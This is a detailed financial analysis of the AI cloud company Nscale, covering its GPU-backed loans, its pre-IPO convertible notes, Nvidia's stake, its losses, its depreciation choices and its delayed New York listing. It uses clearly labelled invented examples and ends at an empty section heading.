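Nscale has no committed lenders for its West Virginia site, but by the end of September 2026 it had arranged up to $5.2 billion of loans for its other sites. It had also agreed to sell $3.36 billion of notes that turn into shares at its IPO, about 60% of them to Nvidia. Before that, it relied mainly on the roughly $3.3 billion it had raised from shareholders.

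### The four loans

Nscale relies mainly on delayed draw term loans, in which lenders agree to a limit and the borrower takes the money in stages as needed. It announced its first large one, for $1.4 billion, in February (Nscale, 2026). Two more followed in August for sites in the US, and a group of banks lent separately for the data centre at Narvik.

| Loan | Limit | What it pays for | Lenders or arrangers |
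|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, February 2026 | $1.4 billion | GPUs in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK | funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx |
| Narvik, August 2026 | $790 million | data centre | ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and Eksfin |
| Ward County, Texas, August 2026 | $1.85 billion | GPUs, networking, storage and cooling | arranged by JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs |
| Madison, North Carolina, August 2026 | $1.2 billion | refit of the site, GPUs and networking | arranged by Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan |

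The February lenders also included Stonepeak and Neuberger, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$1.4 Billion GPU Financing* (2026). Most of these lenders are investment funds, whose lending is known as private credit. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* ranks the loan among the largest private credit deals tied directly to AI hardware in Europe. Narvik's lenders are ordinary banks and Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency, so Norwegian taxpayers carry a little of the risk there.

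Drawing a loan in stages saves interest, because the borrower pays the full rate only on what it has drawn, and usually a small fee on the rest. It also protects both borrower and lender if a project falls through. For example, the February loan covers clusters in the UK. If Nscale had meant some of it for Loughton, which Microsoft left in October, it could leave that part undrawn.

### How a subsidiary borrows against its chips

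The Texas borrower is Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC. An SPV, or special-purpose vehicle, is a subsidiary that exists for one project. Nscale described both US loans as senior secured, which means the lenders have first claim on the assets the borrower has pledged. Nscale has not published a full list of those assets, but in loans like these they usually include the GPUs, the right to the customer's payments, the subsidiary's bank accounts and the shares in the subsidiary.

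In an invented example, a subsidiary buys $1 billion of GPUs with $700 million from lenders and $300 million from Nscale. The customer signs a five-year contract at $350 million a year. The subsidiary repays the loan in five equal installments of $140 million, plus 9% interest on whatever it still owes.

In the first year, the rent goes into an account that the lenders control. The subsidiary first pays $80 million for electricity, maintenance and other running costs, because the customer would stop paying if the machines stopped. The lenders then receive $63 million of interest and $140 million of principal. The remaining $67 million goes to Nscale, which can spend it elsewhere. Loan agreements often block this last payment if the site falls behind on its targets, so Nscale could receive nothing from a site that is earning money.

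The separate company limits the damage if one site fails. Unless Nscale has guaranteed the debt, the Texas lenders can't claim the chips in Portugal. But Nscale's other creditors can't claim the Texas chips until the Texas lenders have been repaid. Holders of Nscale's unsecured convertible notes therefore rank behind the secured lenders at every site, and shareholders rank behind the noteholders.

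This arrangement helps explain how a company that lost $1.02 billion in six months could get investment-grade ratings, the better half of the rating scale, on both US loans. The agencies were mostly judging whether the sites' customers would pay, and in Ward County that customer is Microsoft. Nscale didn't publish the exact ratings. It also left out the interest rates, repayment dates and initial amounts drawn, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*.

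### If the customer leaves or the chips lose value

The resale value of the chips matters to the lenders only if the customer in the example leaves early and stops paying. Todorova warned in August that much of this lending assumes GPUs stay useful for five to six years, and that lenders could have too little collateral if the chips lose value faster than that.

The table compares the example loan with two ways the chips' value could fall, in millions of dollars. In the slow decline, the chips lose the same amount of value each year and are worth nothing after six years. In the fast decline, they lose 40% of their remaining value each year.

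| Years after opening | Loan still owed | Chips, slow decline | Chips, fast decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 560 | 833 | 600 |
| 2 | 420 | 667 | 360 |
| 3 | 280 | 500 | 216 |
| 4 | 140 | 333 | 130 |
| 5 | 0 | 167 | 78 |

If the customer leaves after two years and the chips have lost value slowly, selling them repays the lenders and leaves Nscale with $247 million. If the chips have lost value quickly, the sale leaves the lenders $60 million short and Nscale with nothing.

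The lenders would probably look for another tenant before selling. If the new tenant paid 40% less, or $210 million a year, the subsidiary would have $130 million after running costs to meet a bill of about $178 million in the third year. Nscale would have to cover the shortfall, or the lenders would have to give the subsidiary more time to pay.

The lenders lose money only if the customer leaves and the chips are also worth less than expected. The two are likely to happen together, since cheaper chips give a customer more reason to leave. Lenders can protect themselves by lending less against each chip, demanding faster repayment, or refusing to lend without a customer as strong as Microsoft. The February loan was a little looser. Most of it was for clusters with signed contracts, but Nscale said it also provided cash for clusters still in its "pipeline", which presumably had no signed customer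 yet.

### The loans don't cover everything

The two US loans differ greatly relative to the size of their sites, at $30 million per megawatt for Madison and only $6.7 million for Ward County. The planning documents for West Virginia put chips at about $35 million per megawatt. At that price, the equipment for Ward County's 275 MW would cost $9.6 billion, and the $1.85 billion loan would cover less than a fifth of it. Some of the chips there will be an older model, which may be cheaper, but it's hard to see how the loan could be enough.

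Nscale could pay for the rest with its own money, further loans as each hall fills, or advances from Microsoft. More loans seem likely. Microsoft's original Texas order was worth roughly $12.5 billion at the reported price per GPU, almost seven times the loan, so Nscale has plenty of contract left to borrow against. But its largest unfinished site outside West Virginia probably also needs billions more.

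At $7.3 million per megawatt, the Narvik loan is also too small to buy many chips. It is for the data centre itself, which should last much longer than the GPUs and is easier for an ordinary bank to lend against.

### From $137 million of debt to $5.5 billion

Nscale had very little debt until the summer of 2026. Its debt totaled $78.9 million at the end of 2025 and $137.4 million at the end of June, according to Dina. Nscale therefore owed at most a tenth of its $1.4 billion European loan more than four months after signing it, even though its GPUs in Portugal and Norway were already running. It had probably bought those GPUs mostly with shareholders' money. Lenders often require the owner to put in its own money first, so that it has something to lose.

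Three months later, on 30 September, the total was $5.5163 billion, according to EconoTimes. Neither Dina nor EconoTimes breaks this figure down, but the convertible notes account for a large part of the increase. 格隆汇's *AI云计算公司Nscale在IPO前通过可转换票据融资33.6亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial report, says Nscale received $2.36 billion when the sale closed. The announcement came on 25 September.

| Part of the debt on 30 September 2026 | Estimate |
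|---|---|
| Convertible notes | $2.36 billion |
| Debt Nscale already had in June | $0.14 billion |
| Other new borrowing | $3.02 billion |
| Total | $5.52 billion |

On this estimate, the notes are about 43% of the debt. Most of the other $3.02 billion probably came from the four secured loans, which would mean Nscale had drawn around 60% of their combined limit. The $3.02 billion is close to the $3.05 billion combined limit of the two US loans, but that may be a coincidence, since a company rarely draws all of such a loan in its first month. Nscale may also record the notes at more than the cash it received, because they convert into shares at a discount, in which case the secured loans would be a smaller part of the total.

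Nscale had $3.58 billion of cash on the same day, $1.94 billion less than its debt. About two thirds of that cash must have come from the notes, unless Nscale spent some of the proceeds in those last few days. The debt will fall to about $3.2 billion if the notes convert at the IPO and nothing else changes.

Nscale's debt will soon rise if it builds what it has sold. In June, CoreWeave had contracts worth about as much as Nscale's are now. It already owed $35 billion and still had most of that work ahead of it. Nscale told investors in November that it would need more capital to fund its business and growth, and CoreWeave's debt suggests the amount will be large.

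### The $3.36 billion of convertible notes

A convertible note begins as a loan and later turns into shares. It suited Nscale in September because the company could raise money without agreeing on a share price weeks before the IPO was supposed to set one. The investors get a discount for committing early, and if the listing fails, they remain creditors.

On 25 September, Nscale (2026) announced the $3.36 billion pre-IPO financing, led by Third Point, Daniel Loeb's hedge fund. The other investors include Nvidia, Apollo, Citadel, Hudson Bay Capital, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and 8090 Industries (Stanciuc, 2026). Nscale received $2.36 billion immediately and was to receive the other $1 billion from Nvidia in mid-November.

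The first public filing made Nvidia's commitment look smaller than it was. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on that filing, described an agreement of 15 September to sell $2.1 billion of notes to investors and another $1 billion of notes or non-voting shares to Nvidia. The amended filing in November showed that Nvidia had committed $2 billion in total, so it must also have provided about $1 billion of the money that arrived in September.

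| Investor | Sought in early September | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Third Point and others | up to $1.5 billion | about $1.36 billion |
| Total | up to $3.5 billion | $3.36 billion |

Third Point led the financing, but Nvidia is putting in more than all the other investors combined. The $140 million shortfall seems to have come entirely from the others. They are putting in only 9% less than Nscale asked them for, which doesn't suggest much reluctance, but the round is large mostly because of Nvidia, which has its own reasons to invest.

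### Who bears the cost of the discount?

The notes convert into shares at a double-digit percentage discount to the IPO price, but Nscale hasn't published the exact figure. In the same month, Nvidia bought shares in another company, SB Energy, at 10% below that company's IPO price, so 10% is a reasonable guess at the minimum.

The notes also have a $30 billion valuation cap, according to Channel Insider's *Nscale Seeks $3.5B in Pre-IPO Funding With Nvidia in Talks*. Holders of capped notes normally convert them into shares as if the company were worth no more than the cap. If Nscale listed at $40 billion, they would get their shares at a 25% discount to the IPO price.

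If Nscale sold shares to the public at $40 each, the noteholders would convert at $30. Their $3.36 billion would get them 112 million shares, worth $4.48 billion. At the full price they would get 84 million, so the discount would give them an extra 28 million shares, worth $1.12 billion.

Nscale pays none of this in cash. Its existing shareholders, such as Aker and the company's founder, bear the cost because they own 2.8 percentage points less of the company. IPO buyers pay $40 for a share worth $40 if the price already accounts for the extra shares. If buyers overlook those shares, they bear part of the cost too.

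The table assumes a 10% discount, a $30 billion cap and holders who can choose whichever gives them the lower price.

| Valuation at the IPO | Discount for noteholders | Their gain on $3.36 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 10% | $0.37 billion |
| $30 billion | 10% | $0.37 billion |
| $35 billion | 14% | $0.56 billion |
| $40 billion | 25% | $1.12 billion |
| $50 billion | 40% | $2.24 billion |

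Even at $35 billion, the highest valuation Stanciuc reported Nscale was seeking, the cap is worth only about $190 million more to the noteholders than the discount alone. The cap becomes expensive for existing shareholders only if the listing goes better than expected, when they can best afford it.

Reports of the terms differ slightly, though. Hedgeweek's *Third Point set to lead Nscale’s $1.5bn pre-IPO convertible funding*, which cites Reuters, describes a discount that adjusts up to a $30 billion valuation. In early September, Stanciuc wrote that the discount shrinks as the valuation rises and then stops adjusting. If only the discount is fixed above $30 billion, holders would still get 10% off at a $40 billion valuation, which would cost existing shareholders $0.37 billion. Later that month, Stanciuc reported that the conversion price itself stops changing at $30 billion. If that fixed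 price already includes a 10% discount, holders would pay 32.5% less than the IPO price at a $40 billion valuation, which would cost existing shareholders $1.6 billion. The final terms could therefore change the cost to existing shareholders by more than $1 billion.

Such a discount can also encourage early investors to sell soon after the listing, since they profit even if the shares fall a little. Nscale expects substantially all its holders to agree not to sell for 180 days, according to Rijo. This would delay these sales and leave noteholders with the risk that the shares fall in the meantime.

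The notes convert into shares only when the listing is complete. Until then Nscale owes the money, and a long postponement would leave it with more than $2 billion of debt that it had expected to convert. How serious that would be depends on the notes' due date and interest rate, neither of which appears in the published accounts of the deal.

### What Nvidia gets from Nscale

Nvidia is first of all Nscale's supplier. By September, Nscale had contracted for about 194,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, in addition to the older models it was already running. Nvidia has not promised Nscale priority, so it could send scarce chips to other customers.

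Nvidia is also a shareholder. In its 2025 Series B, Nscale issued Nvidia warrants, which are rights to buy shares on agreed terms. 杨 reported that Nvidia now holds more than 5% of the company in non-voting shares, so it can profit if Nscale grows but can't vote on who runs the company. After the IPO, Nvidia will be the only holder of such shares.

The $2 billion of convertible financing will increase Nvidia's stake. At a $40 billion valuation with the cap applied, the notes would convert into about 6.7% of Nscale. Including its existing shares, which the conversion would dilute, Nvidia would then own a little over a tenth of the company. Until the notes convert, Nvidia is one of Nscale's largest unsecured creditors.

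Nvidia has invested in many customers besides Nscale. Stanciuc put its shareholdings in companies that buy its chips at around $99 billion. Nvidia also supports some neoclouds without giving them money directly. *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia began offering to rent back their unused GPUs at a fixed rate, which gives lenders a minimum income to rely on if a customer leaves. Nvidia later joined a $500 billion financing platform, of which it may guarantee up to $125 billion. Gioino names CoreWeave and Nebius among the main beneficiaries of such guarantees, but not Nscale.

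### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

Nvidia gives Nscale $2 billion, Nscale spends it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the money as revenue. Critics say sales like these make demand look stronger than it is. A chip supplier can almost always find a buyer if it also provides the money, and the problem appears only when the buyer can't rent out the chips.

The amounts suggest this is at most a partial description of Nscale. Assuming a Rubin GPU costs $50,000, Nscale's 194,000 would cost $9.7 billion, almost five times Nvidia's $2 billion. Most of the money for the chips has to come from lenders and other investors, who don't profit from selling the chips.

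Nscale's defenders can also point out that its rent comes from customers who want the computing power for their own businesses. Microsoft and Anthropic have signed contracts worth up to $88.4 billion. Microsoft supports this argument better than Anthropic does, because it can pay from its own profits and didn't need a loan to start using AI. It also ordered most of its Nscale chips in 2025, long before the convertible notes.

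Anthropic's demand is less independent of Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia may therefore have put money into both Nscale, which buys the chips, and Anthropic, which rents them. But $10 billion is small compared with Anthropic's total commitments for computing power, and Anthropic has large revenues from its own customers. It would want the chips even without Nvidia's money, though perhaps slightly fewer of them.

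The objection is more convincing as a warning about risk than as a claim that the sales aren't real. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and lose money on the shares and notes it holds in its customers. It would then be less able and less willing to finance them, just as other investors were leaving too. This would hurt Nscale more than CoreWeave, because Nscale has much more left to build. Nvidia's investment also may not be an independent vote of confidence in Nscale, because Nvidia, unlike Third Point, can afford to pay too much for the shares if it earns enough on the chips.

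### Jensen Huang's resignation

According to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as its chief executive on 12 November 2026, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Nscale amended its filing the same day.

Neocloud shares fell that day, CoreWeave's by about 9% and Nebius's by 16%. The resignation accounts for only part of these falls, since CoreWeave had risen 25% the day before and Nebius had also published a weak forecast.

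Joe Kaiser, an AI infrastructure investor, told Gioino that lenders might now value Nvidia's guarantees less, which would put the neoclouds that rely on them at risk. This is probably too pessimistic about signed deals, because a written guarantee binds Nvidia no matter who runs it. Lenders have more reason to worry about future deals. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns*, Franzen (2026) asked how much America's AI expansion depends on investors' faith in Huang as a dealmaker. Dina relayed a report by The Information that venture investors and founders expect Nvidia to slow its dealmaking. The same report listed Nscale among the companies whose deals depend on Nvidia continuing to invest at its current pace.

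The first test for Nscale was whether Nvidia would pay the remaining $1 billion. Nvidia had agreed to do so in September, before the scandal, and Nscale said in its amended filing that it still expected the sale to close around 16 November. An interim chief executive would have had little reason to break a signed agreement in her first week. If Nvidia paid on time and took notes, Nscale's debt would have risen to about $6.5 billion, before it drew any more on its loans.

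Chip deliveries are also unlikely to change soon. The analyst Nick Patience expects very little difference for customers in the short term, because demand doesn't depend on who runs Nvidia and the company's product plans extend years ahead. Reuters reported growing support in Congress for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Those limits would not directly affect Nscale, whose sites are in Europe and the US, and they could leave more chips for other buyers.

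Patience also recalls asking Huang in Berlin in October about Europe's energy problems. Huang answered that if a site is late, the computing equipment goes somewhere else. That policy could spare Nscale from paying for chips before a hall is ready, but Nscale could also lose its place in the queue and miss a customer's deadline even after finishing the building.

The resignation matters most for West Virginia, where Nscale still needs at least $30 billion. Lenders have to consider what happens if Anthropic leaves, and an offer from Nvidia to rent the unused chips would ease much of that worry. Huang might have made such an offer to keep a large order. If his successor is more cautious, Nscale will probably have to put in more of its own money or pay lenders higher interest.

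## Why does Nscale lose so much money?

Nscale lost $1,020.1 million in the first half of 2026, more than $7 for every dollar of revenue. The cost of running its data centres accounts for only a small part of the loss. The table shows the main lines that Rijo took from the September filing, in millions of dollars. The middle column covers the second half of 2025, calculated by subtracting the first half from the full year.

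| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.4 | 22.6 | 140.6 |
| Cost of revenue, before depreciation | 7.8 | 37.8 | 189.6 |
| Cost per $1 of revenue | $0.75 | $1.67 | $1.35 |
| Product and technology | 7.9 | 12.0 | 51.3 |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends directly on its service, which for a neocloud is mostly rent, electricity, maintenance and site staff. In the first half of 2026, Nscale's cost of revenue exceeded its revenue by $49.0 million, and product and technology expenses added another $51.3 million. These two amounts account for about $100 million, a tenth of the loss. The other $920 million came from sales and administration, depreciation, share awards and financing items.

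In preliminary figures for the nine months to September, Nscale estimated an operating loss of $837.5 million and a net loss of $1,691.9 million, according to EconoTimes. The operating loss includes depreciation and share awards. Interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments account for the remaining $854.4 million, about half of the net loss.

The next table estimates the rest. It assumes that direct costs and product and technology costs had the same ratio to revenue in the third quarter as in the first half. The depreciation estimate assumes 25,000 GPUs at $50,000 each with a five-year life, with an average of half of them running in the first half and all of them in the third quarter.

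| Part of the nine-month loss | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs in excess of revenue | about $107 million | 6% |
| Product and technology | about $112 million | 7% |
| Depreciation | about $125 million | 7% |
| Sales, administration and share awards | about $493 million | 29% |
| Items below the operating loss | $854 million | 50% |

Only the last row comes straight from Nscale's figures; the other rows are estimates. Unless those estimates are badly wrong, Nscale would still have lost several hundred million dollars without the financing items, and most of that loss would not have come from running its sites.

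### Losses that cost no cash

Ordinary interest can't explain much of the $854 million. Nscale owed only $137.4 million at the end of June and took on most of its debt in August and September, so its interest for the nine months was probably well under $100 million. Dina gives a net loss of $433.3 million for the first nine months of 2025, while the operating loss was only $67.6 million. Nscale can't have paid the $366 million difference in interest, because for most of that period it had raised less than $200 million in its announced funding rounds.

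Nscale's losses most likely come from a rise in the value of financial instruments that convert into shares. When a company owes investors shares instead of money, accountants often record this as a debt and revalue it every quarter. If the shares become more valuable, the debt grows and the company records a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone.

Nscale's valuation rose almost fivefold between September 2025 and March 2026, which would have made such promises much more expensive. The $433 million SAFE that Nscale sold just after its Series B may have added to its losses this way. If the SAFE let holders buy shares at a hypothetical 20% discount to the March price, they would have received shares worth $541 million, and Nscale would have recorded a loss of $108 million. The warrants it gave Nvidia could have had a similar effect.

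The convertible notes may explain a good part of Nscale's $671.8 million loss in the third quarter. At a 10% discount, the $2.36 billion it received in September would convert into shares worth $2.62 billion. If Nscale recorded the notes at that value, it took a $262 million charge, equal to 39% of the quarter's loss, within days of selling them. The remaining $1 billion from Nvidia could add a charge of about $110 million in the fourth quarter. Exchange rates, tax and losses at joint ventures may also account for some of the $854 million.

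Existing shareholders bear a cost because other investors get shares cheaply. But these charges are a poor guide to whether the data centres make money, because Nscale records a larger loss when it becomes more valuable and would record a gain if its value fell. The charges on the notes should stop once the notes convert at the IPO.

Share awards cost no cash either. A company values the shares it promises to staff and directors and usually spreads the expense over the years in which they earn them. Nscale had reasons to promise many in 2026, since it was hiring quickly and preparing to list. Some of the $493 million in the table must be salaries, advisers and marketing, but a company of this size seems unlikely to spend that much on them in nine months, so share awards are probably a large part. Many private companies also make awards that staff receive only if the company lists. If Nscale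 has done this, it will record much of the expense in the quarter of the IPO.

### Why direct costs were higher than revenue

A tenant usually has to record rent from the day it gets access to a building, even if it spends the next six months installing equipment. Suppose Nscale leases a 10 MW data hall for $1.5 million a month, gets access in January, and the customer accepts its chips in July. Nscale would record $9 million of rent before it earned anything. Once the hall is full, about 4,500 GPUs at $3 an hour would bring in nearly $10 million a month, and rent would be only 15% of revenue.

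Empty leased space is the most plausible reason for Nscale's high direct costs. Computer Weekly reported in March that Nscale had capacity available in leased data centres in Slough and North Carolina, but neither was among the five sites running in August. If the leases had started, Nscale was paying for both with no revenue from either. At the rent in the example, its 165 MW of colocation space would cost $149 million per half-year, most of the $189.6 million in direct costs, though Nscale probably hadn't taken over all of that space by June. Electricity is much too cheap to be the reason, since running all 55 MW for the whole half-year would have cost under $15 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour.

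Nscale also has to hire and train technicians, test the machines and pay for network connections before a customer accepts anything. At Glomfjord it had to deal with a fire and leaking pipes too. By contrast, Nscale records the cost of putting up buildings and buying chips as an asset and charges it to profit later, through depreciation. The losses so far therefore include almost nothing for West Virginia's engines and buildings.

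The half-year figures also combine two very different quarters. Revenue rose from about $37 million in the first, according to The Next Web, to about $104 million in the second. Nscale credited much of the half-year's growth to GPUs in Portugal and Norway that began operating during those six months. If direct costs had been spread evenly, at $95 million a quarter, second-quarter revenue would have covered them. But costs probably rose too, so revenue may have only come close to covering them.

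Nscale may also be losing money because its rents are low. Nebius's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, told analysts that medium-term leases bring in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt per year, according to The Next Web's *Nebius revenue grew 454%*. Nscale's third-quarter revenue worked out to about $12 million a year for each of the 55 MW it was running in August. Some of that space may have been empty, and the two companies may measure megawatts differently. But Nscale agreed the price of much of its capacity with Microsoft in 2025, and its contracts fix prices for years, so it can't charge those customers more now that the market has risen. If low prices account for much of the losses, filling its data centers will help less than Nscale hopes.

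### Cash can arrive before revenue

Nscale normally can't record a customer's advance payment as revenue until it provides the service. If a contract's rent starts low and rises later, Nscale may have to record the average rent from the beginning, so its early revenue would be higher than the cash it collects. If it did separate design or construction work for a customer, it could record revenue for that work before the data hall opened. It still couldn't record rent from an unfinished hall in either case.

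Customer advances matter more when judging cash flow. The Next Web reported that most of Nebius's cash came from customers paying in advance. If Anthropic paid Nscale in advance too, Nscale could report healthy cash flow from operations while its data centres still lost money. An investor can check for this by subtracting the increase in customer advances from operating cash flow.

### Do the chips last four years or six?

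Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. For $1 billion of GPUs, Nscale would record a cost of $167 million a year over six years or $250 million a year over four, though it spends the same cash either way.

The table shows the profit, in millions of dollars, of the invented subsidiary from the section on loans, which rents out $1 billion of GPUs for $350 million a year over five years. Profit is revenue minus interest, depreciation and $80 million of running costs. The table assumes that the chips are worthless when the contract ends.

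| Year | Profit, six-year life | Profit, four-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −43 |
| 2 | 53 | −30 |
| 3 | 66 | −18 |
| 4 | 78 | −5 |
| 5 | −76 | 257 |
| Total | 161 | 161 |

With a six-year life, the subsidiary looks profitable from the start, then has to write off the last $167 million in year five. With a four-year life, it reports losses for four years and a large profit in the fifth. The total is the same, but an investor who saw only the first year could reach opposite conclusions about the business depending on which life was used.

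Neoclouds disagree about how long GPUs last. In their 2025 accounts, CoreWeave assumed six years and Nebius assumed four. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have accused CoreWeave of using the longer life to flatter its profits, according to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, an anonymous wiki. EconoTimes doesn't give the life that Nscale uses. Six years would be fairly easy to defend for chips that a customer has rented for about that long, and Nscale's contracts average 5.7 years. It would be harder to defend for chips on four-year contracts, because Nscale would be counting on two more years of rent from old machines.

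The choice makes little difference to Nscale's results so far. At $50,000 per GPU, it would change annual depreciation by about $104 million on the first 25,000 GPUs and by about $808 million on the 194,000 Rubin GPUs that Nscale has contracted for. The second figure is more than Nscale's annualized third-quarter revenue.

Depreciation also starts only when equipment is ready to use. Chips waiting for an unfinished data hall lose market value, but Nscale doesn't have to record depreciation on them yet, so a delay can make its losses look smaller for a while.

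### Is Nscale losing money because it is building ahead?

Nscale argues that it has to pay for sites and staff before customers start paying, and that its results will improve as the halls fill. Deutscher reports that Nscale expects its profit margins to improve. The accounts give this some support. Direct costs fell from $1.67 per dollar of revenue in the second half of 2025 to $1.35 in the next half-year. Nscale's operating loss also grew slightly more slowly than its revenue, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $3.17 in the first nine months of 2025 to $2.72 a year later.

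That is a small improvement for a company whose revenue grew 14-fold. Nscale can reply that it kept opening sites, so it always had new halls that customers weren't using yet. This is reasonable, but a business that could never make money at its current prices could give the same explanation. Building ahead also doesn't explain the half of the loss that falls below the operating line.

Nebius, another neocloud, reported positive adjusted earnings for the first time, at $236.2 million, while its operating loss widened from $111.2 million to $175.9 million. Adjusted earnings exclude interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, so Nscale could also report a positive figure long before it makes a profit.

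The 50,000 GPUs that Nscale was running in November allow a rough estimate of how low its direct costs need to be. Its active contracts should bring in about $340 million a quarter, the middle of the range estimated earlier. If the chips cost $2.5 billion and last six years, depreciation is $104 million a quarter. Interest at 9% on about $3 billion of secured loans adds $68 million. Direct costs would then have to stay below $168 million, or 49% of revenue, to leave anything for engineers and administration. If the chips last four years, the limit is 34%. Direct costs were 135% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

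| Figure in later quarters | Would support Nscale's case | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue by early 2027 | $280 million to $400 million a quarter | still under $200 million |
| Direct costs | less than half of revenue | close to revenue even at full sites |
| Operating loss before depreciation and share awards | shrinking while new sites open | growing as fast as revenue |
| Depreciation and interest | growing more slowly than revenue | growing faster for several quarters |
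| Write-downs of chips | none, or small | large or repeated |
| Operating cash flow without customer advances | positive once the sites are full | still negative |

The sites in Portugal and Norway that opened in early 2026 offer the fairest test, because they will have been running for a year by the middle of 2027. If Nscale publishes their costs separately and those costs still take up most of the rent from those sites, it can no longer attribute its losses to empty halls.

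## What might Nscale be worth, and where does the listing stand?

In early December 2026, Nscale had not yet sold any shares to the public. Unnamed people cited by 东方财富网 on 4 December said it was considering listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, though the date could still change or even be brought forward. Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, but investors had suggested $16 billion to $19 billion.

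### The filing timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2026 | Reuters reports that Nscale has hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan for an IPO |
| 17 February | first confidential draft |
| May, June and August | three amended drafts, also confidential |
| 18 September | public S-1, with the price range and number of shares blank |
| 12 November | amended S-1, with both still blank |
| 3 December | report that the listing has moved to 2027 |

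The US regulator reviews early drafts in private, which lets a company fix problems before competitors and customers can read its accounts. The company must then publish the S-1 at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where it formally offers the shares to investors. It normally adds a price range just before the roadshow, collects orders for a week or two and sets the final price the evening before trading begins.

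A blank price is therefore normal in a first public filing, as 24/7 Wall St. explained in September in *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026). The outlet expected Nscale to add its valuation in a later amendment, once it finished sounding out investors, but the November amendment didn't include one.

The accounts in a prospectus also go out of date. A company that files an S-1 normally can't use half-year accounts to sell shares after about mid-November, or third-quarter accounts after about mid-February. To list in March, Nscale would normally have to publish audited full-year accounts for 2026. Those would cover the quarter in which Nscale doubled its running GPUs, so investors could check whether its revenue had risen as much as its active contracts suggest.

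### Why did the listing slip?

Nscale missed a September listing because it filed too late. It published the S-1 on 18 September, so it couldn't start a roadshow before 3 October. It probably filed late because it had so much to add. Anthropic signed its contracts in late August, and Nscale agreed to sell the convertible notes in mid-September.

The reasons the listing missed the rest of the year are less certain. Wheatley called Microsoft's exit from Loughton a massive setback for the IPO, but inferred this from the news about the site. On 10 November the Telegraph reported that Nscale's executives were assessing whether to pause the listing until 2027. Reuters said in *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this. The December report makes the Telegraph's account much more believable.

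东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to weaker investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems in Britain and Norway. Both probably affected the listing by lowering the price investors would accept. Investors had less reason to pay $30 billion for Nscale when they could buy CoreWeave or Nebius more cheaply after the November sell-off, and the trouble at Loughton and Glomfjord gave them a reason to seek a discount.

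Delaying the listing would make it harder for Nscale to raise money. The company had previously said it had enough money for at least 12 months, but in November it disclosed that it would need more financing in 2027, according to 东方财富网. A listing would raise money directly and also make it easier to borrow, because lenders prefer companies with regular public accounts and a market value that can absorb losses before the lenders do.

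Nscale is cutting costs in the meantime. Its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, told staff in November that it would hire only for key positions over the next few months and cut non-essential spending, according to 金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026). The company had grown from about 300 employees at the start of the year to about 1,100. The slowdown mainly affects back-office roles and does not affect data centre construction, where Nscale is short of workers.

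The savings can't pay for much of what Nscale has to build. If the 800 additional employees each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $160 million a year, or about half a percent of the $30 billion Nscale still needs for Anthropic's capacity. The cuts should help more with how Nscale looks to investors, since it has to show them that its overheads won't keep growing as fast as its revenue.

### What buyers would get

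Buyers would own ordinary shares in Nscale plc, traded on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. Each share will carry one vote, except Nvidia's non-voting shares, according to Rijo. CoreWeave's founders, like many in technology, kept control through shares with extra votes, so Nscale's shareholders would have more say over their company than CoreWeave's do.

The change from Nscale Limited to Nscale plc is mainly a legal requirement, because English law doesn't let a private limited company offer its shares to the public. Nscale also split each of its shares into 60 in May, with each new share worth a sixtieth as much. Companies often do this before an IPO to lower the share price to a convenient level.

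Nscale has never paid a dividend and doesn't expect to, so buyers can profit only if the shares rise. It plans to spend the proceeds on "general corporate purposes", including data centres, technology and running costs. That wording would let managers put the whole amount into West Virginia or use much of it to cover losses elsewhere.

Nscale qualifies as an "emerging growth company", a US category for smaller and newer issuers, so it can publish two years of audited accounts instead of three and disclose less about executive pay. The reduced pay disclosure matters more than the missing year of accounts, because Nscale was founded only in 2024. The Week's *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026) reports that Josh Payne received £17.2 million in 2025 and describes this as remarkable for the head of such a young company. At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $23 million, or 69% of Nscale's revenue for the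 year, though much of it may have been in shares.

Directors, executives and nearly all other holders are expected to agree not to sell their shares for 180 days after the IPO. This would keep many shares off the market at first, but the price can fall when the period ends. CoreWeave's shares fell by about a third over two days in August 2025, when its own restriction expired just after disappointing results.

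If Nscale lists in March 2027, its founders, directors and early investors could sell shares from September. The first chips for Anthropic are due in late 2027 at the earliest, so they could sell before anyone knows whether the company can open the building that accounts for 43% of its contracted revenue. A longer restriction on these sales, or one tied to the building's opening, would reassure buyers more.

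### Why New York?

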